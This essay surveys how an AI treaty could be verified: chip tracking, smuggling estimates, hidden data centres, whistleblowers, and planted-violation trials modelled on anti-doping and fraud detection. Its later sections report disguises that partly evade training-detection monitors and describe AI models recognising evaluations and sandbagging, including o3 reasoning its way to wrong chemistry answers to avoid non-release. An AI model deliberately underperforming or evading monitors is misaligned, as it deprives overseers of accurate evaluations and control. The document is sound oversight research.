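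New chips are easier to track because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is impossible for now.

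To account for chips that already exist, the verifier has to audit past production and sales. It starts with the number produced, subtracts those at registered sites and those that owners have scrapped, and tries to explain the remainder. Sales records identify the first buyer but often not the next one. An owner could also report working chips as broken, so inspectors would want to see any chips reported that way.

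Public records already account for most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million chips, measured in H100-equivalents, to the companies that own them. They attribute another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to small known owners and unknown ones. They expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

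A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. A public survey of large data centres gives the location of only 15% of the chips. Governments could locate many more by demanding customer records, but even a 1% error in a count of 20 million would be 200,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run.

Barnett adds that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect. An honest government has the related problem of convincing its rivals that its closed military sites contain no unregistered chips.

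### Estimates of smuggled chips

American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, provide a real test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

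Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, made the estimate in two ways. One starts with the chips that were allegedly diverted from legal channels or disappeared, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents according to indictments and press investigations. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about 25% of all smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

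The detection rate affects this calculation most, because the same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling if the rate is 10% as it does if the rate is 80%. Epoch based its choice partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Any such figure depends on a guess about how many offences went undetected. Epoch expects a higher detection rate for this smuggling than for some other illicit trades, because one arrest can expose a smuggler's earlier shipments.

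The other method starts with the black market in China, where reporters have counted sellers and asked about their orders. Epoch AI multiplies an estimated 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 by roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each per year, with separate assumptions for 2025. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000. Epoch AI combines the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, for which prosecutors provide specific quantities.

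The two medians are fairly close, but the methods share some cases and both depend on what reporters could find. Two cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged diversion. In the larger, American prosecutors accuse employees at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. A chip audit would flag the gap of 50,000, but the gap doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch allows that none may have reached China.

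Earlier estimates overlap with this one. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Reports collected by CNAS (2025) describe smugglers who used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys.

Paper records alone reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese university purchases, and shipments worth $13.4 million diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over three years. At $50,000 a chip, a price reported for one smuggled order, those shipments would amount to fewer than 300 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the traffic. But buyers sometimes disclose their plans. According to The Decoder, a Bloomberg investigation found project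 documents for 39 planned data centres in western China. The buyers expected to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips and did not explain how they would get them.

These numbers estimate how many chips are missing from American records, not how many China would hide under a treaty. The chips are legal to sell inside China, and many may be in commercial data centres that Beijing could declare. But smuggled chips lack the paperwork that an audit needs. If China declared 99% of 660,000 smuggled chips, the other 6,600 could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half days.

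### How much compute a state could keep back

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly hold 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) when an agreement like Plan A begins, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies.

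The scenario has roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so its range corresponds to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million, without allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The often-quoted 0.1% is therefore the optimistic end of the range. These figures are a judgement about a contest that has never taken place, and members of the team had different intuitions.

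Plan A itself is slightly more cautious. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group behind it expects to find most chips in giant data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The group assumes that 1.5% of chips will stay hidden and be used to train the most dangerous AI their owner can. It calculates that such a project would have so little compute that it would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

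A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fail even under the optimistic estimate, because 200,000 H100s could reach it in under three hours. Plan A can tolerate hidden chips only because it lets the open projects keep growing and tries to prevent algorithms from leaking to a secret one. Under a complete halt, the same chips would be more dangerous because nobody else would be advancing. The estimate of a decade also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the hidden project found or stole better ones, it could achieve much more with its 1.5%.

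### Heat, power and buildings

Any chips the audit can't account for still need a building, electricity and cooling, which satellite images and utility records can reveal if the site is large enough. The table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten expect for sites of three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, often with cooling towers |
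| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

At 10,000 chips, the largest of these sizes, a site stands out because it has more cooling equipment than is usual for a building of its size. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1,000-chip site is harder to spot because its cooling equipment looks like that of a supermarket or a mid-sized office.

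The paper concludes that sites of 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but that detection gets much worse for smaller sites, even though 1,000 chips could still reach MIRI's ceiling in under a month. The evidence for this is thin. In one open-source study, a program that classified satellite pictures recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

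A government that wants to hide a site can also do more than the owners of those data centres did. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that active concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly says that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it had the chips, so it recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. Spreading training over many small sites would weaken all these signals further.

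Electricity records are of limited help in finding undeclared data centres. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An estimated 335 to 1,325 known data centres use more than 10 MW, and the true number is probably higher. A search would therefore produce a long list of innocent sites. A hidden site drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

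A power meter is far more useful once the verifier has found the site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects training from the regular power fluctuations produced as chips repeat the same cycle of work. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs within a day. It needs a meter at the building that takes at least two readings a second, so it cannot find unknown sites.

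### Research, and the people who do it

Prohibited research may not need a building that satellites could find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. MIRI's draft treaty, on which Scher also worked, would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, so a researcher could do prohibited work without exceeding that limit.

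Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so anyone running a serious project would eventually want more chips. They would also want experienced people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify research restrictions and ranks them by informally weighing their costs and benefits. For covert projects, whistleblowers rank first, followed by intelligence gathering on known suspects, intelligence gathering on unknown ones, and then interviews and international search warrants. No experiment supports this ranking, but it fits the nuclear cases, in which people revealed more than instruments did.

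The chance that a whistleblower exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has a 0.2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 86% with 1,000 insiders, but under 10% with 50. A state would also choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower.

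Incentives can make insiders more likely to report violations. Scher proposes modelling them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People who expose a state project risk much more than their careers. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Scher therefore also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

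Rewards and asylum offers also attract people who make up tips, and a defector's false claims contributed to the misjudgment of Iraq's weapons in 2003. The verifier needs a way to check a tip, preferably before the project can move. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so nobody knows whether a government would let inspectors into a secret laboratory.

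Interviews are easier to start. Inspectors could regularly ask researchers what they have been working on and compare the answers with travel, employment and computing records. A researcher who moves to a country outside the agreement escapes the interviews, although the move would be a reason to ask questions. Scher also lists lie detectors, but would use their results only to prompt further investigation, noting that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

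The verifier can inspect more at companies it already knows about. Scher's suggestions include permanent auditors, like the inspectors that the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI systems that read code and flag prohibited research without showing the code to a rival's staff. The companies would need proof that the system reveals nothing beyond the prohibited research, and the verifier would need proof that the system receives all the code and that nobody has tricked it.

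Automating research would weaken the search for covert projects in particular. If AI systems wrote the code and ran the experiments, a secret project would employ fewer people who could inform on it or attract notice by changing jobs. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem of all because, once research was automated, chips would be the only essential input left to find.

A covert group that is short of chips might take its new methods to a large monitored data centre for the final training run. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of such runs for techniques that nobody has published or declared. A developer would have to explain where an unfamiliar method came from, even if the experiments behind it had left no trace. The review cannot detect a project that has enough hidden chips to do its own final training run.

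## Measuring what the checks miss

Earlier examples assumed a check that catches 70% of violations. In practice, a verifier has to measure that rate. It can't do this from its own inspection records alone, because a missed violation is recorded as a clean result. The verifier can plant violations and count how many the check catches. It can also estimate the total number of violations from an independent source and compare that with the number caught.

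### Planted samples and mock bombs

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sends test samples to the laboratories that analyse athletes' urine and blood. Meija and Barroso (2023) report in *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* that each laboratory gets 15 samples a year that it knows are tests. It also gets five "double-blind" samples, which look exactly like an athlete's and arrive from the organisations that send it real samples. The double-blind samples are the better measure of everyday work, since a laboratory that recognises a test can take extra care over it. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories*, in force from January 2027, requires a laboratory to analyse at least 3,000 samples a year, so at most about one in 600 will be double-blind.

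Even a few misses can have consequences. According to CHINADA's *Statement by Beijing Laboratory* (2016), the laboratory reported two false negatives in a double-blind test in October 2015, and WADA suspended it the following April for up to four months. Euronews (2016) reported that it was the only such laboratory in China, so Chinese samples had to go elsewhere. WADA did not give its reasons, but its president said that laboratories could lose accreditation for wrong results on planted samples, and that a suspended laboratory had to reassess its past results. Missing a planted sample casts doubt on the real samples the laboratory has cleared.

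American officials test airport checkpoints in a similar way. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. ABC put the failure rate in a 2017 round at around 80%. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders can't judge how well the investigators hid the items. Software at the checkpoints also inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. This gives many more trials, but it tests only the person watching the screen.

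A few dozen trials are enough to expose a bad check. With 67 misses in 70 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 88% to 99%. Showing that a check is good takes far more work. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)^*n*. With a miss rate of 9.5%, that chance is still 5% for 30 trials, so a verifier that catches all 30 planted violations may be missing almost one real violation in ten. The highest miss rate that fits a perfect record at 95% confidence is

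*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n* once *n* is above about 20.

| Planted violations, all caught | Highest miss rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A laboratory that passes all five of its double-blind samples in a year could still be missing up to 45% of positives, even if all five contained a banned substance. WADA can pool results from about thirty laboratories only if it assumes they are equally good, and the Beijing case suggests they are not.

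Frequent testing can also make people seem better at detection than they are. In a 2005 experiment led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Inspectors who rarely see a violation may grow careless in the same way, so a trial that shows them one every day would overstate how many they catch in normal work.

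### Catching the substance and catching the athlete

A planted sample shows whether a laboratory can find a substance that is in the bottle, but not how often a doping athlete's sample will contain any. In *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019) tested more of the process by giving 48 trained cyclists weekly injections for eight weeks. Half received EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells, and half received a placebo. An accredited laboratory in Ghent tested seven urine samples from each cyclist without knowing who had received which.

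The laboratory's standard test caught 63.8% of the samples from cyclists treated with EPO. A second method, which the laboratory does not use routinely, caught 58.6%. The tests worked best two to six days after an injection and much less well outside that period. The first round of the standard test flagged 4.3% of the placebo samples, but a repeat analysis cleared all of them. Experts who looked at each cyclist's blood values over several weeks identified 91.3% of the treated cyclists, but that comparison included only 23 treated cyclists, so the true figure could be well below 80%.

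The 63.8% leaves out 14 samples from treated cyclists in which the laboratory could see no EPO, natural or injected. Counting those as misses would lower the figure to about 58%. Researchers should decide how to count unreadable results before a trial, when nobody yet knows which choice will make the figure look better.

In an earlier trial in 2008, the physiologist Carsten Lundby and colleagues gave EPO to eight men and sent their urine to two accredited laboratories. During the weeks of heaviest dosing, one laboratory reported all eight men as positive, while the other reported none as positive and seven as suspicious. The Cologne anti-doping laboratory, which had agreed to take part in the project, responded in German Sport University Cologne's *EPO-Studie* that the published results were factually wrong and that nobody had properly checked the data. A verifier that measures its own miss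 rate should expect similar objections from anyone whose performance looks poor in the results.

### From the number caught to the true number

Once a verifier knows a test's error rates, it can correct the share of positives for them. If *P* is the true prevalence, the test flags a share *P* × *Se* correctly and (1 − *P*)(1 − *Sp*) by mistake. These add up to the observed positive rate, and solving for *P* gives a formula that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

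true prevalence = (positive rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that 2% of tests are positive, that the test catches 10% of violators and that it never accuses an innocent party. The true prevalence is then (0.02 + 1 − 1)/(0.10 + 1 − 1) = 20%. Other assumptions give very different answers from the same 2%:

| Sensitivity | True prevalence if specificity is 100% | True prevalence if specificity is 99% |
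|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 25% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% |

At a specificity of 98%, false positives alone would account for every positive test, and the estimate would be zero. When violations are rare or hard to catch, a reliable estimate requires knowing the false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

The sensitivity must also describe the same thing as the positive rate. Heuberger and colleagues report that laboratories found EPO or similar drugs in 305 of 200,451 urine samples between 2012 and 2017, or 0.15%. Dividing this by the 63.8% sensitivity from their trial gives 0.24%, which would be the share of samples taken from athletes during or just after a course of injections like the one in the trial. It is not the share of athletes who used EPO at some time in the year, because most of those athletes would have been tested outside that period, if at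 all. A whole testing programme is much less sensitive than its laboratory, and planting samples in the laboratory cannot measure the programme's sensitivity.

### Asking the athletes

Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the true prevalence of doping by asking athletes. Few will admit to it directly, so surveys use a random event to disguise each answer. In one method, athletes think of somebody's birthday, and the date decides whether they answer a harmless question or one about doping. The researcher sees only "yes" or "no" and doesn't know which question the athlete answered. Suppose a third of the athletes get the harmless question and half of those say yes. That group makes up about 17% of all athletes. If 46% of all athletes say yes, the other 29 percentage points come from the two-thirds who got the doping question, so about 44% of them admitted doping.

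Ulrich and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, used this method with 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. They estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships in athletics and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the year before the survey. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of drug tests at the two events were positive, according to the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works.

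The main criticism comes from *Hidden figures*, by Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), who belong to a WADA working group on prevalence. *Hidden figures* reports the results of a second survey method that researchers had used at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and report only how many are true. On average two of the birthday statements are true, so an average count of 2.2 means about 20% admit doping. This method gave 21.2% at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games, with wide margins of error.

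| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Two-question survey | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Counting survey | 21.2% | 10.6% |

Petróczi and colleagues also found signs that 32% of the athletes at the World Championships had not followed the counting survey's instructions. If as many had ticked an answer at random in the two-question survey, a true prevalence of 20% would have appeared as about 30%, because random answers pull that estimate towards 50%. They can't raise it above 50%, so they don't explain the 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. But Petróczi and colleagues cite another study that used both methods on the same respondents and got 55.4% from the two-question survey and 12.8% from the counting survey. That gap seems to come from the methods. Most other surveys of elite athletes give figures between zero and 25%.

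They warn against assuming that the higher number is nearer the truth. There is no better reason to trust the lower one, since *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* notes that athletes probably under-report doping even in anonymous surveys. Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) have since revisited the comparison of the two methods in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*.

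The choice of estimate hardly matters for the World Championships, because drug tests found very few of the dopers on either one. It matters a great deal for the Pan-Arab Games, where dividing the 3.6% positive test rate by each survey estimate gives a detection rate of 6% or 34%. These figures are rough, because the survey covers any kind of doping over a year, while a drug test covers only a few days and the substances the laboratory looks for.

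A verifier could similarly ask AI company staff whether they had worked on an undeclared training run. In a survey of 1,000 employees, the random noise in the two-question method would leave a margin of error of nearly four percentage points. A project known to 50 of them would be barely detectable, and one known to ten would be undetectable. Employees who feared their government might also answer "no" whichever question they got, which would lower the estimate.

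### Undetected fraud and unexplained gas

Researchers can also estimate violations from differences between inspectors. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed "detection-controlled estimation" around 1990 and applied it to American nuclear power plants and tax returns. His method fits two equations together, one for the chance that somebody breaks a rule and one for the chance that a particular inspector notices the violation.

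Suppose two inspectors are randomly assigned to similar plants, and the first finds violations at 12% of them and the second at 6%. Both groups of plants have the same violation rate on average, so the second inspector misses at least half of the violations and the true rate is at least 12%. The true rate is higher if the first inspector also misses some, but the data don't show how many. To estimate that number, Feinstein's equations rely on assumptions about what makes people cheat and what makes cheating visible. If every inspector overlooks the same kind of violation, the estimate will leave it out too.

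When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, all its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old books closely. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used this to estimate how much corporate fraud normal scrutiny misses. They compared the frauds that came to light at these companies with those at companies that had used other auditors. If, say, fraud emerged at 9% of the former Andersen clients and 3% of the others, and the two groups had been equally honest, normal scrutiny would have caught only a third of what intense scrutiny did.

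They found that normal scrutiny catches a third of frauds, and they estimate that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. They assume that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. They found no sign that the clients were, but if so, normal scrutiny catches more than a third. It catches less than that if the new auditors also missed some frauds.

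Verifiers of AI restrictions could estimate what routine checks miss without waiting for a scandal. Each year, they could pick a few declared data centres at random, inspect them exhaustively, and compare the findings with what the routine checks had reported. The American tax authority long used unusually thorough audits of randomly chosen returns for this purpose. Yet from a study of returns for 1976, it concluded that for every dollar of unreported income its auditors found without the help of documents from employers or banks, they missed another $2.28.

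Atmospheric scientists have an advantage over tax auditors, because the gases they measure mix through the whole atmosphere. CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and they reported that production had fallen almost to zero. Its concentration in the air should then have dropped at a predictable rate, since chemists know how fast sunlight breaks the gas down and roughly how much leaks from old foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that after 2012 the concentration had fallen only about half as fast as before. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

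This measurement revealed a violation that no national report contained, but not its location. A year later, another group used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where environmental investigators had already found foam makers using the gas. Emissions fell sharply by 2019. The first publication came about five years after the increase began.

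Training an AI model releases nothing that spreads around the world and stays there for decades. The closest equivalent is the chip audit described earlier. It too gives a total that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about a particular building, but a frontier training run could go undetected within its margin of error.

### Error rates of AI monitoring

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power consumption. Software that classifies what chips are doing had recognised training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators who tried to deceive it. Three studies have since partly filled these gaps.

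In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use, to detect hidden training. They trained a classifier on more than 1,400 runs, then alternated for five rounds between inventing ways to disguise training runs and improving the classifier. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they withheld each of their 20 families of disguises in turn and measured how often the classifier caught runs from the withheld family. It caught 92% of the disguised runs on average, but fewer than 90% for five of the families, and the results on the hardest workloads ranged from 43% to 87%. An operator who could falsify the readings would defeat the classifier entirely.

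In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that weakness by clamping the verifier's own probe around the power cables of a single chip. Their classifier detected three disguises it had not been trained on at least 99% of the time, and a fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. They then added a rule for the trace that the fourth disguise leaves, which raised detection to at least 98%. Since they wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, the 48% to 88% range is a better guide to how well the probe would detect a new one.

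| | Undisguised training caught | Hardest disguise caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: readings from nine types of chip | 98.9% | 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: probe on one chip | 94–100% | 48–88% |
| Kimpson and colleagues: simulated meter at the building | at least 96% | 27% of five-minute periods, 87% of runs within a day |

Longer monitoring doesn't always help. With the simulated meter, the test that Kimpson and colleagues used would never raise an alarm for 25 of the 200 best-disguised runs, however long it continued. Whether the test misses a run depends on that run's rhythm, so it would miss the same runs again. But in experiments with a small language model, the disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result, so a developer who escaped detection would get about half as much out of the same chips.

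False alarms are less well understood, and nobody has yet published a false-alarm rate measured at a working data centre. A rate of 1% for each five-minute period would produce almost three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues combine the periods into a single test and report three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days. At that rate, a hundred sites each starting a new test every day would produce about 55 false alarms a year. The researchers have not checked their model of honest inference against a real data centre, and they warn that some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of questions, may have the same rhythm as training.

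The chip-reading classifier has a measured false-positive rate of 3.06% on undisguised work. Suppose a verifier ran it on 10,000 chips and it flagged 400. The correction formula would then estimate that about 1% of the chips were training if none of the training was disguised, and about 2.4% if all of it used a disguise that the classifier catches only 43% of the time. But if the true false-positive rate were 4%, false positives would account for all 400 flags. A verifier would have to measure the rate at each site before drawing conclusions about small amounts of hidden training.

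### Models that recognise a test

Some restrictions depend on what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it. A law might forbid the release of any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. The verifier then gives the model tasks and scores its answers. A false negative is a dangerous model that scores too low. Sometimes the evaluators lack the time or skill to bring out what the model can do (a process called elicitation), and later testing may reveal more. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests, or the model could hold back without anyone intending it to. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

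The UK's AI Security Institute ran a planted-violation trial in 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, performing worse when they appeared to be under evaluation. A second team could not reliably identify them. Questioning the models failed because the sandbagging ones convincingly imitated weaker models. Examining the models' internal workings seemed promising but also gave misleading results. Further training worked best, since a single correct example of the task was enough to restore the hidden ability. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The verifier also may not have a correct example to train on for the most dangerous abilities.

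Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of 1,000 conversations and tasks, some from evaluations and some from real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of the model's alignment. The model had remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo doubted the results would mean much.

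Most of this work concerns how models behave, not how capable they are, and a model can recognise a test without cheating on it. But in 2025 Apollo and OpenAI did find a model deliberately underperforming on a capability test. They gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test, along with a document that said models scoring above 50% would not be released. In some runs o3 reasoned that it should get most of the ten questions wrong, and did. The researchers had designed the situation to elicit this behaviour, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

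The best-known precedent is Volkswagen, which from 2009 sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive. The cars ran cleanly during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The laboratory test had a sensitivity of zero for this violation, so years of passing it were no evidence that the cars complied on the road.

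Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, was mostly within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for over a year and admitted to the software only when regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

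The AI equivalent of a road test is to compare a model's answers in evaluations with its answers to real users, for instance by replaying a sample of recorded traffic. This would work for common abilities such as programming, but badly for weapons design, because few users ask for it and the provider blocks most who do. Volkswagen's engineers also had to write their cheat into the code, where investigators could later find it. A model, however, may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it, and nobody can yet reliably detect this from its weights.

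### A planted-violation trial in a data centre

No one has published a blind trial of training detection in a working data centre. A trial could start by testing the 90% detection goal discussed earlier. To show with 95% confidence that monitoring catches at least 90% of violations of a given kind, a verifier would need to plant 29 violations and detect them all. It could miss one if it planted 46, or two if it planted 61, provided it decided in advance how many to plant.

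A planted violation has to stay under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, because exceeding the cap is forbidden even for a test. At the rate used earlier, training on 1,000 H100s for a day takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP. The planting team could train an old, published design and delete the weights afterwards. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, each run would cost $60,000 and 29 of them about $1.7 million. A one-day run tests whether the monitors would notice in time to stop a longer one, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a violation spread thinly over many months.

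Neither the developer nor the verifier should choose the dates of the test runs. A developer that wanted lenient monitoring to look adequate might make the runs easy to find, and a verifier that wanted more access might make them too hard to find. A neutral team could draw the dates, sites and methods at random, then publish a hash of the list before the trial starts. The list itself stays secret, so the monitors can't pay extra attention on those dates. Once the team reveals the list, a developer caught in a genuine violation can't claim it was part of the trial.

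The runs have to pass through the data centre's normal systems under ordinary names, because otherwise the monitors may learn to recognise the trial rather than the training. Spreading 29 runs over ten sites and a year means about one run per site every four months, which is rare enough to show whether human analysts stay alert. The same year provides over 3,000 honest site-days. If none of them produced a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would be below 0.1% per site-day with 95% confidence. Those days should include legitimate jobs that resemble training, such as large batches of inference and permitted fine-tuning.

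Some planted runs should be disguised, and the people who design the disguises need a realistic chance of evading detection. They could have a copy of the monitoring equipment, several months to practise on it and a bonus for every run that escapes. The team then needs to plant at least 29 runs of each type, because a high overall detection rate can hide a low rate for one type. Suppose the team plants 30 runs of each of four types, one of them disguised, and the monitors miss eight disguised runs but catch all the others. They have caught 93% of all the runs but only 73% of the disguised ones, which are the type a real violator would use.

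The rules also have to define what counts as a detection. An alarm that a technician dismisses should count as a miss, and so should a report that reaches the verifier after the agreed deadline. The organisers could publish the miss rate for each type of run while keeping the successful disguises secret. They would have to repeat the trial whenever new chips or training methods arrived.

Governments could test their search for undeclared sites in the same way, by installing a thousand chips in an unmarked building in a friendly country and giving a search team a year to find them. Governments could afford only a few such trials, and if the team found three sites out of five, the true detection probability could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The trials also wouldn't test detection by informants, who exposed most of the secret nuclear programmes, because the staff of a planted site would have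 no violation to report.

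## Storing material so that it can be tested later

A verifier that keeps samples and records can re-examine them when a better method is developed or an informant suggests where to look. But the verifier has to choose the right material to keep before knowing what the later test will be, and must be able to show years later that nobody has changed it.

### Two bottles and a ten-year limit

An athlete who gives urine for a doping test divides it between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. The laboratory tests the A bottle and leaves the B bottle sealed in case the result needs to be confirmed. When too little urine is left to do this, WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lets the laboratory split the contents of one bottle, test the first part and keep the second for confirmation.

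The laboratory must also keep a chain of custody, which is a record of where each bottle has been and who has handled it. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) requires this record to be unbroken and the store to be secure, with urine frozen at −15°C or colder. If samples travel to an outside store without staff supervision, the laboratory must put tamper-evident seals on the A bottles or on their box. It must seal every B bottle individually, and if it has already opened one, the athlete, a representative or an independent witness must watch the resealing.

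Laboratories do not keep most samples for long. They must keep urine for three months if it tested negative and for six if the result was positive or unclear. They may then throw it away unless the result is in dispute or somebody has asked for long-term storage, which can last until ten years after collection. The organisation that asks for it normally pays.

An anti-doping organisation has about three months to decide whether a clean-looking sample is worth keeping. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing* requires a written strategy for this and lists kinds of sample to favour, including those that experts have recommended keeping, those that might suit a future test, and those from athletes who won medals, broke records or did unexpectedly well. The organisation must record its reasons if it rejects an expert recommendation to store a sample, or discards a stored one early without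 re-testing it.

Choosing samples this way should catch more dopers per bottle than choosing at random, but the results can't show how common doping was, because the athletes whose samples are stored are not typical. A verifier that wanted both to catch violators and to estimate how common violations were would also have to keep some samples chosen at random.

The ten-year cap on storage matches the time limit for bringing a case. A sports body has to notify the athlete, or make a reasonable attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation. *Prosecuting historic doping* explains that the athlete has a complete defence after that. The limit rose from eight years to ten in 2015, and the 2027 Code does not change it. Laboratories may keep samples longer only if they anonymise them, so a test invented after ten years can help researchers but cannot lead to a ban.

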